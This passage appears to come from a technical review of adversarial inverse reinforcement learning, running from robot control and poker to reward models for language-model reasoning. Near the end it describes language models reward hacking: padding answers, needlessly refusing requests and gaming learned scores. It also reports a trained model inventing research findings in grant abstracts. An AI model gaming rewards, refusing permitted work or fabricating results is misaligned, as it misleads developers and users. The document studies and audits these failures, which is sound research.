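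| What carried over to the new environment | Maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, an agent trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. An agent trained on the state-action reward took its old route, which the wall now blocked. GAN-GCL, the version that classifies whole trajectories, failed with both kinds of reward because it had not learned the original task well, so restricting the reward to the state is not enough if training fails.

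The ant result is more mixed. The new policy turned the body to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, although the expert had run sideways. A policy copied from the expert could not have found this gait, and GAIL's policy, which was nearly optimal on the intact ant, didn't move forwards at all. But training with the recovered reward achieved only 41% of the score that the same algorithm reached with the true reward. The recovered reward evidently favoured moving forwards but missed something else that mattered for learning to do it well.

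The state-only restriction can also make imitation worse. A separate test used 50 demonstrations per task and kept the environment the same. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,840, state-only AIRL scored 892, and the expert scored 1,811. The standard reward for this task includes a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward can't represent, but the penalty is probably too small to explain the whole gap. On a swimming task the two versions scored almost the same, at 139 and 136.

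### Later transfer tests

Later studies, including the maze tests by Gleave and colleagues and by Diwan and colleagues, found AIRL's rewards less reliable. In two 2024 papers, Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this unreliability to the algorithm that trains the policy. The papers are by overlapping teams and describe the same five transfers, so the second does not independently replicate the first.

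One transfer repeats the 2017 maze test, and two others move a reward into a more complicated maze. The remaining two disable the ant's legs or double their length. In each case, Zhang and colleagues ran AIRL, training the policy with either PPO, which learns only from trajectories of the current policy, or soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older ones. They then froze the reward and trained a new policy in the changed environment, again with either PPO or SAC, which gives four combinations.

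Recovering the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC gave results close to those from the true reward in all five transfers. Using PPO for both stages worked well in the simplest maze transfer but fell behind in the others. Both combinations recovered the reward with PPO, so the weaker results probably came from training the new policy. Rewards recovered with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. SAC had learned well from rewards recovered with PPO, so the main problem here must have been the rewards.

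Yet AIRL imitated the expert better with SAC than with PPO. On four locomotion tasks, it learned faster and reached higher returns, close to the expert's. Comparing the two versions by the return of the policy trained alongside the reward would therefore favor the SAC version, even though its rewards transfer badly.

Zhang and colleagues took six versions of the reward from the last million steps of training in the maze, and another six for the ant. All twelve transferred well, so the good results did not depend on exactly when training stopped.

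The explanation is less convincing than the experiment. The random-matrix paper by Zhang and colleagues attributes the result to extra variance from reusing old data. It calculates this variance from the weights that correct for the difference between the old policy and the current one, but standard SAC doesn't use these weights, so the calculation doesn't describe the algorithm tested. Another possibility is that SAC's stored transitions also served as the classifier's negatives. The reward would then reflect the difference between the old policies and the current one, as in the offline case.

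It is also not entirely clear from the papers which part of the discriminator was used as the transferred reward. The theory in both papers concerns the state-only network g, but the pseudocode in the random-matrix paper transfers the discriminator's full log-odds.

### Poker

Mazes and walking robots suit AIRL because their physics is deterministic, or nearly so, and the agent can see everything relevant. In poker, by contrast, the cards are dealt at random, each player sees only part of the state, and the payoff comes at the end of the hand. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) tested AIRL on two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, using more than a million state-action pairs from a public archive of online games.

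They used the learned reward to train a new poker agent with deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q with a neural network. Its opponent was an agent trained with the same algorithm on actual winnings. Over a million tournaments, the agent with AIRL's reward lost an average of 0.693 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who gave up every hand immediately would lose about 0.75, so the agent had learned almost nothing useful about winning from AIRL's reward.

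Silue and colleagues then tried a modified method, H-AIRL. Its policy learns partly from AIRL's reward and partly by imitating the expert's actions directly. This can make the policy resemble the expert so quickly that the classifier has nothing left to learn from, so H-AIRL also adds noise to the policy's actions and gradually reduces it. Where the true reward is known, the discriminator can learn from that too, by minimising

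(1 − β) L_AIRL + β E_expert[(f(s, a) − r_true(s, a))²].

L_AIRL is the usual classification loss, and β is zero when the true reward is unavailable. The agent with H-AIRL's reward won 0.096 big blinds per hand against the same opponent. Professional players consider a margin of 0.05 meaningful.

It is hard to say what caused this large improvement, because Silue and colleagues do not report which tasks used the true reward. If poker was one of them, H-AIRL had information about the payoffs that AIRL lacked. They also tested both methods on five standard control tasks, and in most of them new agents learned faster or reached higher returns with H-AIRL's reward than with AIRL's. None of these tests changed the environment, and they acknowledge that H-AIRL doesn't separate the reward from the dynamics.

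The poker data also lack folds, because a player who folds doesn't show her cards and the researchers had to leave those hands out. The expert therefore appears never to fold, which a classifier can't distinguish from a strong dislike of folding. Both methods had this gap in their data, so it can't by itself explain why one did so much better, but it may have contributed to AIRL's losses.

### A classifier trained once on robot data

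All the systems described so far collect new trajectories during training. ORIL, the 2020 method of Żołna and colleagues, instead works from a fixed log and trains its classifier once, on expert demonstrations and unlabelled episodes. The classifier is trained on only half of the unlabelled episodes, which makes it harder to memorise the data it will later score. ORIL then labels every recorded state with the classifier's score and trains a policy offline. The policy imitates a recorded action only when a learned value function assigns that action a higher value than the policy's own choice.

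The main tests used a simulated robot arm with camera images as input. Each of the four tasks had 8,000 episodes of 400 steps. For each task, Żołna and colleagues picked 161 to 298 of the successful episodes at random as demonstrations. They needed the true reward to identify the successful episodes, but discarded it afterwards. The table shows average returns on two of the tasks.

| Source of the training signal | Sliding a block | Stacking a banana |
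|---|---|---|
| True reward | 312 | 300 |
| Classifier with positive-unlabelled correction | 214 | 257 |
| Classifier that must ignore early differences | 224 | 178 |
| Classifier with neither safeguard | 173 | 232 |
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all the data | 103 | 210 |

The positive-unlabelled correction helped on both tasks, probably because it reduced memorisation or changed the scale of the scores. The row with rewards of 1 and 0 shows the effect of complete memorisation, which was much worse than cloning on the sliding task. Even the corrected classifier reached only 69% of the return obtained with the true reward on that task.

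ORIL also did better than cloning on five of nine other control tasks, matched it on three and did worse on one. It was fairly robust to bad data. When Żołna and colleagues doubled the size of a walking dataset by adding poor episodes, ORIL's score went from 829 to 836, while the score from cloning all the data fell from 396 to 248. On a humanoid running task, though, ORIL's score fell by 27%.

Żołna and colleagues also applied an off-policy version of GAIL directly to the fixed logs, and its returns were close to zero. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to running an unmodified adversarial method offline. They suspect that the main problem was training the policy without an algorithm designed for offline data. The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would have produced a sensible reward with a better policy learner.

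### Fitting a reward inside a learned simulator

Another approach replaces the missing environment with a model. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, introduced Offline ML-IRL, which has no discriminator but uses the same comparison between expert and policy:

1. Fit several models of the dynamics to all the recorded transitions, and set a penalty for states and actions where their predictions are uncertain.
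2. Improve the policy inside the learned model, using the current reward minus the penalty.
3. Take one expert trajectory from the data and generate one trajectory from the policy in the model.
4. Raise the reward along the expert's trajectory, lower it along the generated one, and return to step 2.

Zeng and colleagues prove that if the model is accurate for the states and actions the expert visits, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere, the fitted reward explains the expert's actions almost as well as the best reward in the allowed class. The guarantee is about likelihood, so it doesn't distinguish between rewards that explain the actions equally well.

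Their experiments used D4RL, a public collection of data recorded from simulated robots. Its *medium* datasets come from a partly trained policy, its *medium-replay* datasets contain the data collected while training such a policy, and its *medium-expert* datasets mix medium and expert trajectories. For each task, the method received 5,000 expert demonstrations and used one of these datasets to fit the dynamics. The table gives the method's return as a share of the expert's, averaged over six runs.

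| Data for the dynamics model | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 70% | 63% | 74% |
| Medium-replay | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Medium-expert | 95% | 92% | 78% |

Every row used the same demonstrations, so the improvement down the table comes from the data used to train the model. This fits the theory, because the medium-expert data cover the expert's behaviour best. Cloning the demonstrations alone reached 80%, 37% and 43% on the three tasks. Offline ML-IRL had the highest score in all six half-cheetah and walker comparisons, but another method was always ahead on the hopper. The gap was small with the medium-replay and medium-expert data, but Offline ML-IRL came last of the four methods with the medium data.

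Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the reward was useful on data it was not learned from. They took the reward learned from the medium-expert dataset, used it to label every transition in the medium-replay dataset, and trained a new policy offline on the labelled transitions. The results were similar to running the full method on each dataset. The reward can therefore score transitions that were not used to fit it, including many from poor policies. But both datasets come from the same simulated robot with the same physics, so a heavily shaped reward would also do well on this test.

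One competing method, CLARE (Yue and colleagues, 2023), also fits a dynamics model and lowers the reward on simulated transitions. It raises the reward on expert data and, more cautiously, on other recorded data where the model seems reliable. Zeng and colleagues argue that when experts supply only a small part of the recorded data, this leads the policy to match all of that data instead of the expert.

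CLARE's results differ greatly between studies. The table compares half-cheetah returns from Zeng and colleagues' experiment with those from a later study, *OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025). Both studies used expert and medium data.

| Method | Zeng and colleagues | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 623 | 4,770 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 11,231 | 9,468 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4,472 | 2,426 |
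| OffSim | – | 11,620 |
| Expert | 12,175 | 12,174 |

Ahn and colleagues used 10,000 expert and 10,000 medium transitions. The half that came from experts may explain some of CLARE's improvement, but a sevenfold difference also suggests that the implementation matters a great deal. In both studies, the new method scored highest.

### OffSim and the source of its reward

OffSim trains its reward and its simulator against each other. The reward r(s, s′) depends on a state and the next one. Starting from the expert's recorded states and actions, a transition model generates possible next states. The reward then minimises

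E_model[r(s, s′)] − E_data[r(s, s′)] + ½r²,

so it falls on generated next states and rises on recorded ones. The model learns to generate next states with high rewards while keeping its predictions varied. Once both are ready, a policy trains inside the model, with an additional penalty for departing from the expert's actions.

This objective is a strange way to infer preferences because both averages use the expert's own actions, so the reward isn't trained to distinguish those actions from the alternatives. If the transition model became perfect, the two averages would cancel and the last term would push the reward to zero everywhere. The reward in the basic form of OffSim therefore measures errors in the transition model. An extended version, OffSim+, also compares behaviour by requiring the average reward on expert data to exceed the average on other data by a margin m.

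Ahn and colleagues tested three robots, each with five combinations of expert, medium and random data, and averaged the results over seven runs. OffSim scored best in 13 of the 15 cases, and Offline ML-IRL in the other two. The margin contributed little to these results, improving returns by only about 1% to 6% over a margin of zero, which in effect treats all the data as expert data. A policy can evidently do very well on these tasks even if its reward barely distinguishes good demonstrators from bad ones, perhaps because the penalty keeps it near the expert's actions.

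The choice of learning algorithm mattered far more. On the half-cheetah task with expert and medium data, SAC scored 11,620 and PPO scored 297 in the same learned simulator. Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulated trajectories being only five steps long, which suits SAC because it stores and reuses transitions.

They also examined the reward directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the half-cheetah reward averaged almost exactly 1 for expert transitions, 0.18 for medium ones and −0.29 for random ones. The averages were nearly the same on transitions it had not seen, which shows that it had not merely memorised its training data. But the training objective required a gap between expert and other data, so the gap is only weak evidence that the reward agrees with the true one.

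### Ranked trajectories and simpler rewards

TROFI, from Sestini and colleagues, needs no expert data, only a ranking of some trajectories from worse to better. It draws short segments from two ranked trajectories i and j and fits a state-only reward with the model

P(j ranks above i) = exp R_j / (exp R_i + exp R_j),

where R_i and R_j are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two segments. Every segment takes the rank of its whole trajectory, including segments where nothing important happened. The reward for a state therefore partly reflects how typical that state is of good trajectories, much like the scores from outcome resampling. TROFI then labels the whole dataset and trains a policy with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

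Although the method is meant for human rankings, Sestini and colleagues ranked the trajectories in these experiments by their true returns, so the rankings had none of the errors or disagreements that people would introduce.

On 12 D4RL datasets and a 3D game, TROFI's total score was 1,052, slightly higher than the 1,026 obtained with the true reward. However, for each D4RL dataset, this total includes only the best of four versions, which ranked 100%, 50%, 10% or 5% of the trajectories. Without the true returns, a user would not know which version to choose for each dataset. When the same version is used on all the D4RL datasets, the total is between 960 and 987, just below the true reward's 992. This is still good, since ranking only 5% of the trajectories reached 97% of the true reward's total.

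The comparison also included ORIL and OTR, a 2023 method by Luo and colleagues that doesn't train a reward model. OTR pairs the states of each recorded trajectory with those of an expert demonstration so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The further a state is from the expert states it is paired with, the lower its reward. The table shows averages of the published scores, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

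| Source of the reward | Nine datasets without pure expert data | Three pure expert datasets |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 75.0 | 105.6 |
| TROFI, best version for each dataset | 77.7 | 105.9 |
| TROFI, 50% ranked throughout | 74.6 | 105.4 |
| ORIL's classifier | 73.5 | 48.2 |
| OTR's distance to demonstrations | 72.9 | – |
| The same reward for every step | 35.1 | 40.0 |
| Random rewards | 26.2 | 21.6 |
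| Behaviour cloning without a reward | 34.4 | 90.9 |

On the nine datasets without pure expert data, OTR's distance-based reward did about as well as a trained classifier and nearly as well as a reward learned from perfect rankings. OTR's figures come from its original paper, which used a different training setup, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute high returns to a sophisticated reward model. On these robots, it already helps to reward staying near states that a good runner passes through, although that is plainly not the runner's goal. In the 2017 maze, a distance-based reward would keep drawing the agent towards its old route after the wall had moved.

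The reward clearly needs to carry some information, since constant and random rewards did much worse on average, but results varied widely between datasets. On the hopper's expert data, a constant reward scored 95 and the true reward 110, while on the walker's expert data they scored 14 and 110. In the 3D game, the true reward, TROFI, a constant reward and plain cloning all scored between 33 and 35, so TROFI's success there is almost no evidence about the quality of its reward.

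ORIL fails on expert data because, when the unlabelled episodes are as good as the demonstrations, the two sets contain the same kinds of states and an ideal classifier gives every state about the same score. Sestini and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

Training with TROFI's reward led to higher true returns than training with the true reward on nine of the 12 D4RL datasets. Most of the gaps were small, and the comparison used the best version of TROFI for each dataset. On the half-cheetah's medium data, the score was 55 with TROFI's reward and 48 with the true one. Sestini and colleagues also compared the value function in each run with the discounted rewards it was supposed to predict. The correlation was 0.56 with TROFI's reward and only 0.14 with the true one. TROFI's reward apparently worked better for training because it was easier to predict, which helped the algorithm choose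 between recorded actions.

### Which experiments tested the reward

The experiments differ in what they measured and in where the new policy had to act.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Where the new policy acted |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, random worlds | Learned reward against true reward, and return | Changed environment |
| Fu and colleagues, maze and ant | Return | Changed environment |
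| Zhang and colleagues | Return | Changed environment |
| Silue and colleagues | Return, and winnings at poker | Original environment |
| Żołna and colleagues | Return | Original environment |
| Zeng and colleagues | Return, including on a relabelled second dataset | Original environment |
| Ahn and colleagues | Return, and average reward for each type of data | Original environment |
| Sestini and colleagues | Return, and accuracy of value estimates | Original environment |

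Only the experiments in random worlds compare the recovered reward directly with the true reward at each state. All the methods tested in changed environments collect new trajectories during training. The offline experiments kept the original physics, so a reward that encoded the expert's advantage, or just measured distance to the expert's states, could do well in all of them. The offline results are good evidence that fixed data can produce a useful training signal, but very weak evidence that the signal is what the expert valued.

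### What clean experts leave out

Most demonstrators in the control experiments are policies trained on the true reward. In the 2017 maze and ant tests, the expert and the learner were even trained with the same algorithm. The assumption that the expert roughly maximises a reward, with some randomness, is therefore true by construction. The learner can also represent the rewards used, such as those for running forwards or reaching a goal. A failure of AIRL under these conditions is informative, but a success doesn't show that the assumption holds for a courier with habits, private information and several aims.

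The mixed datasets are also unusually easy to sort, as in the trajectory-weighting experiments. Ahn and colleagues combined expert data with random data, and almost any classifier can tell a running robot from one moving at random. The simulated physics also involves little chance, so these tests would seldom expose a reward that credits lucky outcomes. Plain AIRL did worst in poker, where chance plays a large part.

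A few of Ahn and colleagues' experiments used only medium data, so the learner had to treat a mediocre policy as the expert. On the hopper task, the demonstrator scored 1,789 and OffSim's policy scored 3,089. This is an excellent result if the goal is better performance. But if the recovered reward fully explained the demonstrator, a new policy with the same degree of randomness would also score about 1,789. Either the recovered reward doesn't describe what the demonstrator was doing, or the new policy pursued the same reward with fewer mistakes, and we can't tell which from the return alone.

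## Experiments on language-model reasoning and agent traces

Language models usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question. A program can often check the answer, but checking each step takes a person or another model. Developers therefore have huge numbers of these *reasoning traces* with known outcomes but very few with labels for individual steps. A *process reward model* scores the steps, and since 2025 several groups have tried to train one without step labels by using inverse reinforcement learning.

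### Text as a decision problem

In a reasoning task, the state is the question plus all the text so far. The action is either the next token (a word or part of one) or the next full reasoning step, and it is added to the text to form the next state. The recorded outcome is usually whether the final answer was right. For an agent playing a text game, an action is one turn, and the state also includes all of the game's output so far.

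Language-model reasoning suits AIRL in one respect. Adding a piece to a text has only one possible result, so the reward for a reasoning step can't depend on luck in the next state. However, each text has only one history, which makes AIRL harder to apply.

Without discounting, a soft-optimal model writes each complete trace with probability proportional to exp R, where R is the trace's total reward. The model's behaviour therefore determines R up to a constant for each question, but not how R is divided among the steps. Suppose a £40 coat is 25% off and a customer pays with a £50 note. The table shows three ways to reward a correct calculation of the change.

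| Step | Reward at the end | Reward at the start | Another split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25% of 40 is 10" | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| "So the coat costs £30" | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| "The change is £20" | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three splits are compatible with the same behaviour. With the last split, the wrong second step, "so the coat costs £50", could earn −6, more than the right step's −8, as long as the wrong trace's total is still 1 lower than the right trace's.

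AIRL usually reduces reward ambiguity by making the reward depend only on the state. This rules out very few reward functions when the state is a growing text, because the state already contains the last action and the dynamics are not decomposable. An analyst can assign any reward to each unfinished text, then choose a reward for each finished text that gives the required total.

Merging states would help. For example, two traces could count as the same state if both include the result that the coat costs £30, even in different words. But someone would have to decide which texts are equivalent, and the studies below all keep the full text or history.

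Having only one history also enlarges the bonus that a classifier gives to states that experts visit. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of all its steps. If the expert and the policy answer the same questions, a classifier that sees the text up to step t therefore has the ideal log-odds

Σ_{i≤t} log [π_E(a_i|s_i) / π(a_i|s_i)].

If the expert is 1.5 times as likely as the policy to write each of the first ten steps, the tenth step's score is 4.05. Only log 1.5, or 0.41, of that comes from the tenth step itself, and the rest comes from the nine before it. A characteristic opening phrase of the expert's would therefore raise the score of every step that follows it.

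### An expert's turns in a text game

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player types commands to complete household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The expert, a language model with 8 billion parameters that won 91.0% of the test games, supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The learner had 3 billion parameters. InversePRM's positive set contains the expert's transitions, and its negative set contains transitions from every version of the learner so far.

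The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

σ(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the action that the current learner would take next, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The difference between the two Q-values plays the part of the one-step reward. Training the classifier therefore produces Q directly, and the learner trains on Q. In this method the "process reward" is a value by design.

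On 134 unfamiliar games, the learner's success rate rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations gave only 63.4%, probably because a copied policy's errors compound. AgentPRM, a companion method that estimates Q from the outcomes of the learner's own games, reached 73.9% and 85.8% in its first two rounds.

Choudhury also tested the scores more directly by letting Q choose among up to 32 candidate turns at each point in the game. This raised the original learner's success rate only from 64.9% to 69.0%. The improved learner's rate rose from 82.8% to 88.0%. Q evidently helped somewhat to choose turns, but most of the gain came from training on it.

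### Correct answers in place of an expert

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside expert. Its positive examples are traces in which the policy itself reached the correct answer, and its negative examples are fresh traces from the current policy, right or wrong. The discriminator has AIRL's form, exp f / (exp f + π), with a whole reasoning step as the action. Each step's score is the discriminator's log-odds for that step.

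This is outcome resampling, so the score should resemble a value, at least when the stored traces come from a policy close to the current one. A step that achieves nothing can still score well if earlier steps have already made a correct answer likely.

The term π makes f harder to learn for a language model than for a robot. A step of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-probability of −11.2. The network f has to account accurately for the length and predictability of each step, because any error in this directly affects the score.

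Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 160,000 questions. Its average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding rose from 48.9% to 57.5%, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o from 2024. The policy's objective gave equal weight to the step scores and to an ordinary reward for correct answers. The table shows the results of using only one of them.

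| Training signal | MATH-500 | AMC | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| Both equally | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |
| Step scores only | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |

The step scores clearly helped in mathematics, though the largest gap on AMC is only four of 83 questions. Training on step scores alone still depends on checked answers, because these determine which traces enter the positive set.

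To select an answer using the same scores, Jin and colleagues generated 64 traces per question, took the lowest step score in each, and added these up across traces that gave the same answer. On three mathematics benchmarks, this beat two existing process reward models by an average of 2.4 and 1.4 points. For a weaker model from a different family, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 28.6% to 46.6%. All these tests measure whether the final answer is correct, so a good estimate of the chance of success should do well on them even if it doesn't show where a trace went wrong.

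### Expert traces from a stronger model

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, return to guided cost learning and treat each token as an action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated four expert traces for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. The method raises the average token reward on positive traces and lowers it on negative ones, weighting each negative trace by exp r(τ) / π(τ). Wu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training a classifier on whole traces.

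In practice, the positive set also includes the policy's own correct traces, and only its failed traces count as negatives. The policy trains on the outcome reward plus the learned reward, which has a weight of 0.05 or 0.1. The table compares the average scores with those from training on the outcome reward alone. Both methods update the policy with RLOO.

| Training signal | 3B model, maths | 3B model, coding | 4B model, maths | 4B model, coding |
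|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Outcome and rePIRL's reward | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

About three quarters of the smaller model's gain in mathematics comes from one benchmark, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The gains in mathematics also shrank to 0.7 and 1.2 points when Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question instead of always choosing the most probable token.

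In an ablation that removed the policy's own correct traces from the positive set, the smaller model's average in mathematics fell from 33.5 to 31.7, the same as with outcomes alone. So the expert's traces by themselves gave no measurable advantage there, and the gain depended on sorting the policy's traces by outcome.

The learned reward carried information about correctness. Wu and colleagues froze it and used it to train a new 4B policy on different problems, with no reward for correct answers. The results were comparable to training on checked answers. They had to add a penalty for badly formatted output to stop the policy from raising its score without solving the problems.

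### Planted errors

A classifier can separate expert traces from policy traces by recognising the expert's style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tried to prevent this in R-AIRL, their method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by putting both expert and policy text in both sets.

- **Positive set:** expert traces, and policy traces that reach the same answer as the expert.
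- **Negative set:** policy traces that reach a different answer, and expert traces with deliberate errors.

For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a program makes the errors by changing operators or numbers, or by swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For medical questions and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of hard multiple-choice questions, another language model writes plausible arguments for wrong answers. Comparing an answer with the expert's is much the same as marking it against an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no verifier.

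R-AIRL's classifier omits AIRL's log π term and the split into g and h. From the text so far, it estimates the probability that the trace belongs to the positive set. Its log-odds are therefore another value estimate, where "success" means belonging to that set.

R-AIRL can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of questions correctly after training with one score per trace, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with a score for every token. Fine-tuning on the expert traces gave 70.1%. Across three models and three datasets, the best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, and that version was usually the one with a single score per trace.

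That is awkward for anyone who wants a per-transition reward. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the dense signal noisy. But even the dense version averages its scores and applies the same advantage to every token in a trace, so these training results can't show whether the scores identify the right steps.

Fanconi and colleagues addressed this in a separate test. They took correct GSM8K traces, changed one operator or number in the working, and kept the final answer. They then looked for the largest drop in score from one position to the next. The table shows how often the largest drop was at the planted error. The chance figures are calculated from the reported gains over chance.

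| Model behind the reward | Every token: within 1 token | Chance | Every 15 tokens: within 7 tokens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% | 11.4% | 65.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% | 12.1% | 86.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% | 11.7% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The paper's headline figure is 86.1%, but the results for every token are more impressive because the chance level is much lower. Looking for a drop in the score also makes sense because the score resembles a value function.

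However, the planted errors are the same kinds of errors as those in training. A corrupted trace is identical to an expert trace up to the planted error, so text before the error occurs in both the positive and negative sets, while text from the error onward occurs only in the negative set. An ideal classifier's score will therefore drop at exactly that point, even if the classifier has learned only to spot altered numbers. The evidence for errors that models make naturally consists of individual examples. In one of these, the score drops at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is right, so the mistake must be in how the model read the problem. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case.

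R-AIRL and the other three methods all generate new traces throughout training, so none is strictly offline. R-AIRL's 250-step warm-up comes closest because it trains only the classifier, on traces from a policy that doesn't change. A fixed log of traces could replace that policy, but the paper's results come from the full procedure.

### Sound reasoning or familiar style

A step could score high because its reasoning is sound, or because it resembles steps in traces that tend to succeed. Careful layout, a confident tone and a typical length may all predict a correct answer without making any step valid.

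R-AIRL's ablation on GSM8K with a 3B model measures part of this. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scoring gives 50%.

| How the sets were built | Answers correct after training | AUROC | Correlation of score with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison of answers | 31% | 62% | 0.18 |
| Policy traces sorted by answer | 56% | 77% | 0.47 |
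| Corrupted expert traces added | 56% | 85% | 0.54 |

The worry about style is justified for the plain adversarial setup, whose scores were only weakly related to correctness. Sorting by answer made the largest difference. The corrupted traces then improved the scores but not the trained policy, and reduced the correlation between the scores and formatting cues from 0.28 to 0.11.

Here, a trace counts as correct if its final answer is correct. A trace that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel goes into the positive set, and its unsound steps count as good examples. A trace with nine sound steps and a mistake at the end goes into the negative set. A classifier can partly correct for this by averaging over many traces, but only if mistakes usually lead to wrong answers.

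Results on subjects a reward model wasn't trained on are harder to interpret. A Llama reward model trained on medical questions improved the selection of GSM8K answers by 12.1 points, as much as one trained on GSM8K. Since it can't have learned arithmetic from medical traces, it may have used arithmetic that the underlying language model had already learned, or it may have learned general signs that a trace is going well. Only the first would be a reason to trust its step scores.

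Optimising against such scores can raise them without improving performance. In Choudhury's experiments with AgentPRM, the learner's score kept rising during training, but its success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores rose too. Fanconi and colleagues report runs in which the learned reward improved but accuracy did not, and this happened more often when the scores were dense.

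A decisive test would show whether the scores depend on a trace's logic or its style. Researchers could rewrite sound traces in the style of flawed ones, and vice versa, then compare the scores. They could also ask people to mark the first error in traces with naturally occurring mistakes and in traces that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. R-AIRL's planted errors come closest to such a test because they leave the final answer intact, but the classifier had already trained on similar errors.

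### Rewarding only the answer

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) scores final answers instead of individual steps. It trains a judge to distinguish reference answers from a model's answers. The judge is given the question and the final answer, but not the working. The model's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being a reference, or zero if the output is badly formatted.

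This avoids having to divide a reward between steps. It needs no expert traces, but it generates new answers throughout training. The table compares it with training with a program that checks the answers, and with fine-tuning on the reference answers.

| Task | Checking program | Judge | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 85.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
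| Chemical formulas from molecular structures | 67.9% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

The runs with a judge could continue longer than those with the checking program, so the small differences mean little. Still, the judge evidently learned something close to correctness from examples alone. It also gave higher scores to wrong answers that were nearly right, which may explain the large gain on the chemical task, where a right-or-wrong reward often gave no signal. Larger judges did better. On the arithmetic puzzles, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 71.8%, while the result in the table needed one with 32 billion.

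Writing abstracts for medical research grants leaves much more room for style than these tasks, where the answer is a number, an expression or a formula. The model wrote an abstract from only the title of a real grant. People with or working towards a biomedical PhD then saw this abstract beside the real one and tried to pick out the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time, so they did no better than guessing. They were wrong 44% of the time with abstracts from the model before training, and 37% of the time with those from the best of three leading commercial models.

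The model's later abstracts contained hypotheses based on what Bou and colleagues call "purported preliminary findings". The model must have invented these findings, since it was given only a title. The judge rewarded abstracts for resembling a good one, which they could do even if the science was false. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

### Reading out what a model was rewarded for

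Auditors can also use inverse methods on a model that is already trained. Most chat models are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a reward model learns from people's preferences and the language model then learns to score well on it. The language model may learn *reward hacking*, which means raising its score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by padding its answers. An outsider usually can't see the reward model, but can compare the language model's behaviour before and after this training.

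Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this by collecting responses to the same prompts from both versions. For each prompt, a network sees one response from the trained version and several from the original, and learns to pick out the trained one. Its ideal score is

R(x, τ) = log [π_E(τ|x) / π_0(τ|x)] + a constant for each prompt x,

where π_E is the trained version and π_0 the original. Under the usual training objective, this is the reward divided by the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Neither version changes during the audit, so a fixed collection of responses is enough. In that sense, the audit is much closer to offline learning than the four step-scoring methods are. But R scores a whole response and gives no reward for each step.

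The next stage looks for the sources of a high score. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, so that each feature contributes a separate amount to R. The analyst supplies responses already known to be hacked, and the method flags any feature that raises the score on them by at least two standard deviations more than it normally does.

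Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of reward hacking: padded answers, needless refusals and deliberate over-optimisation of a flawed reward. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 between R and the true reward, and more than 90% precision in detecting hacked outputs. They also fine-tuned the models to rely less on the flagged features. This substantially reduced hacking, and the models' other abilities stayed within 3% of their original level.

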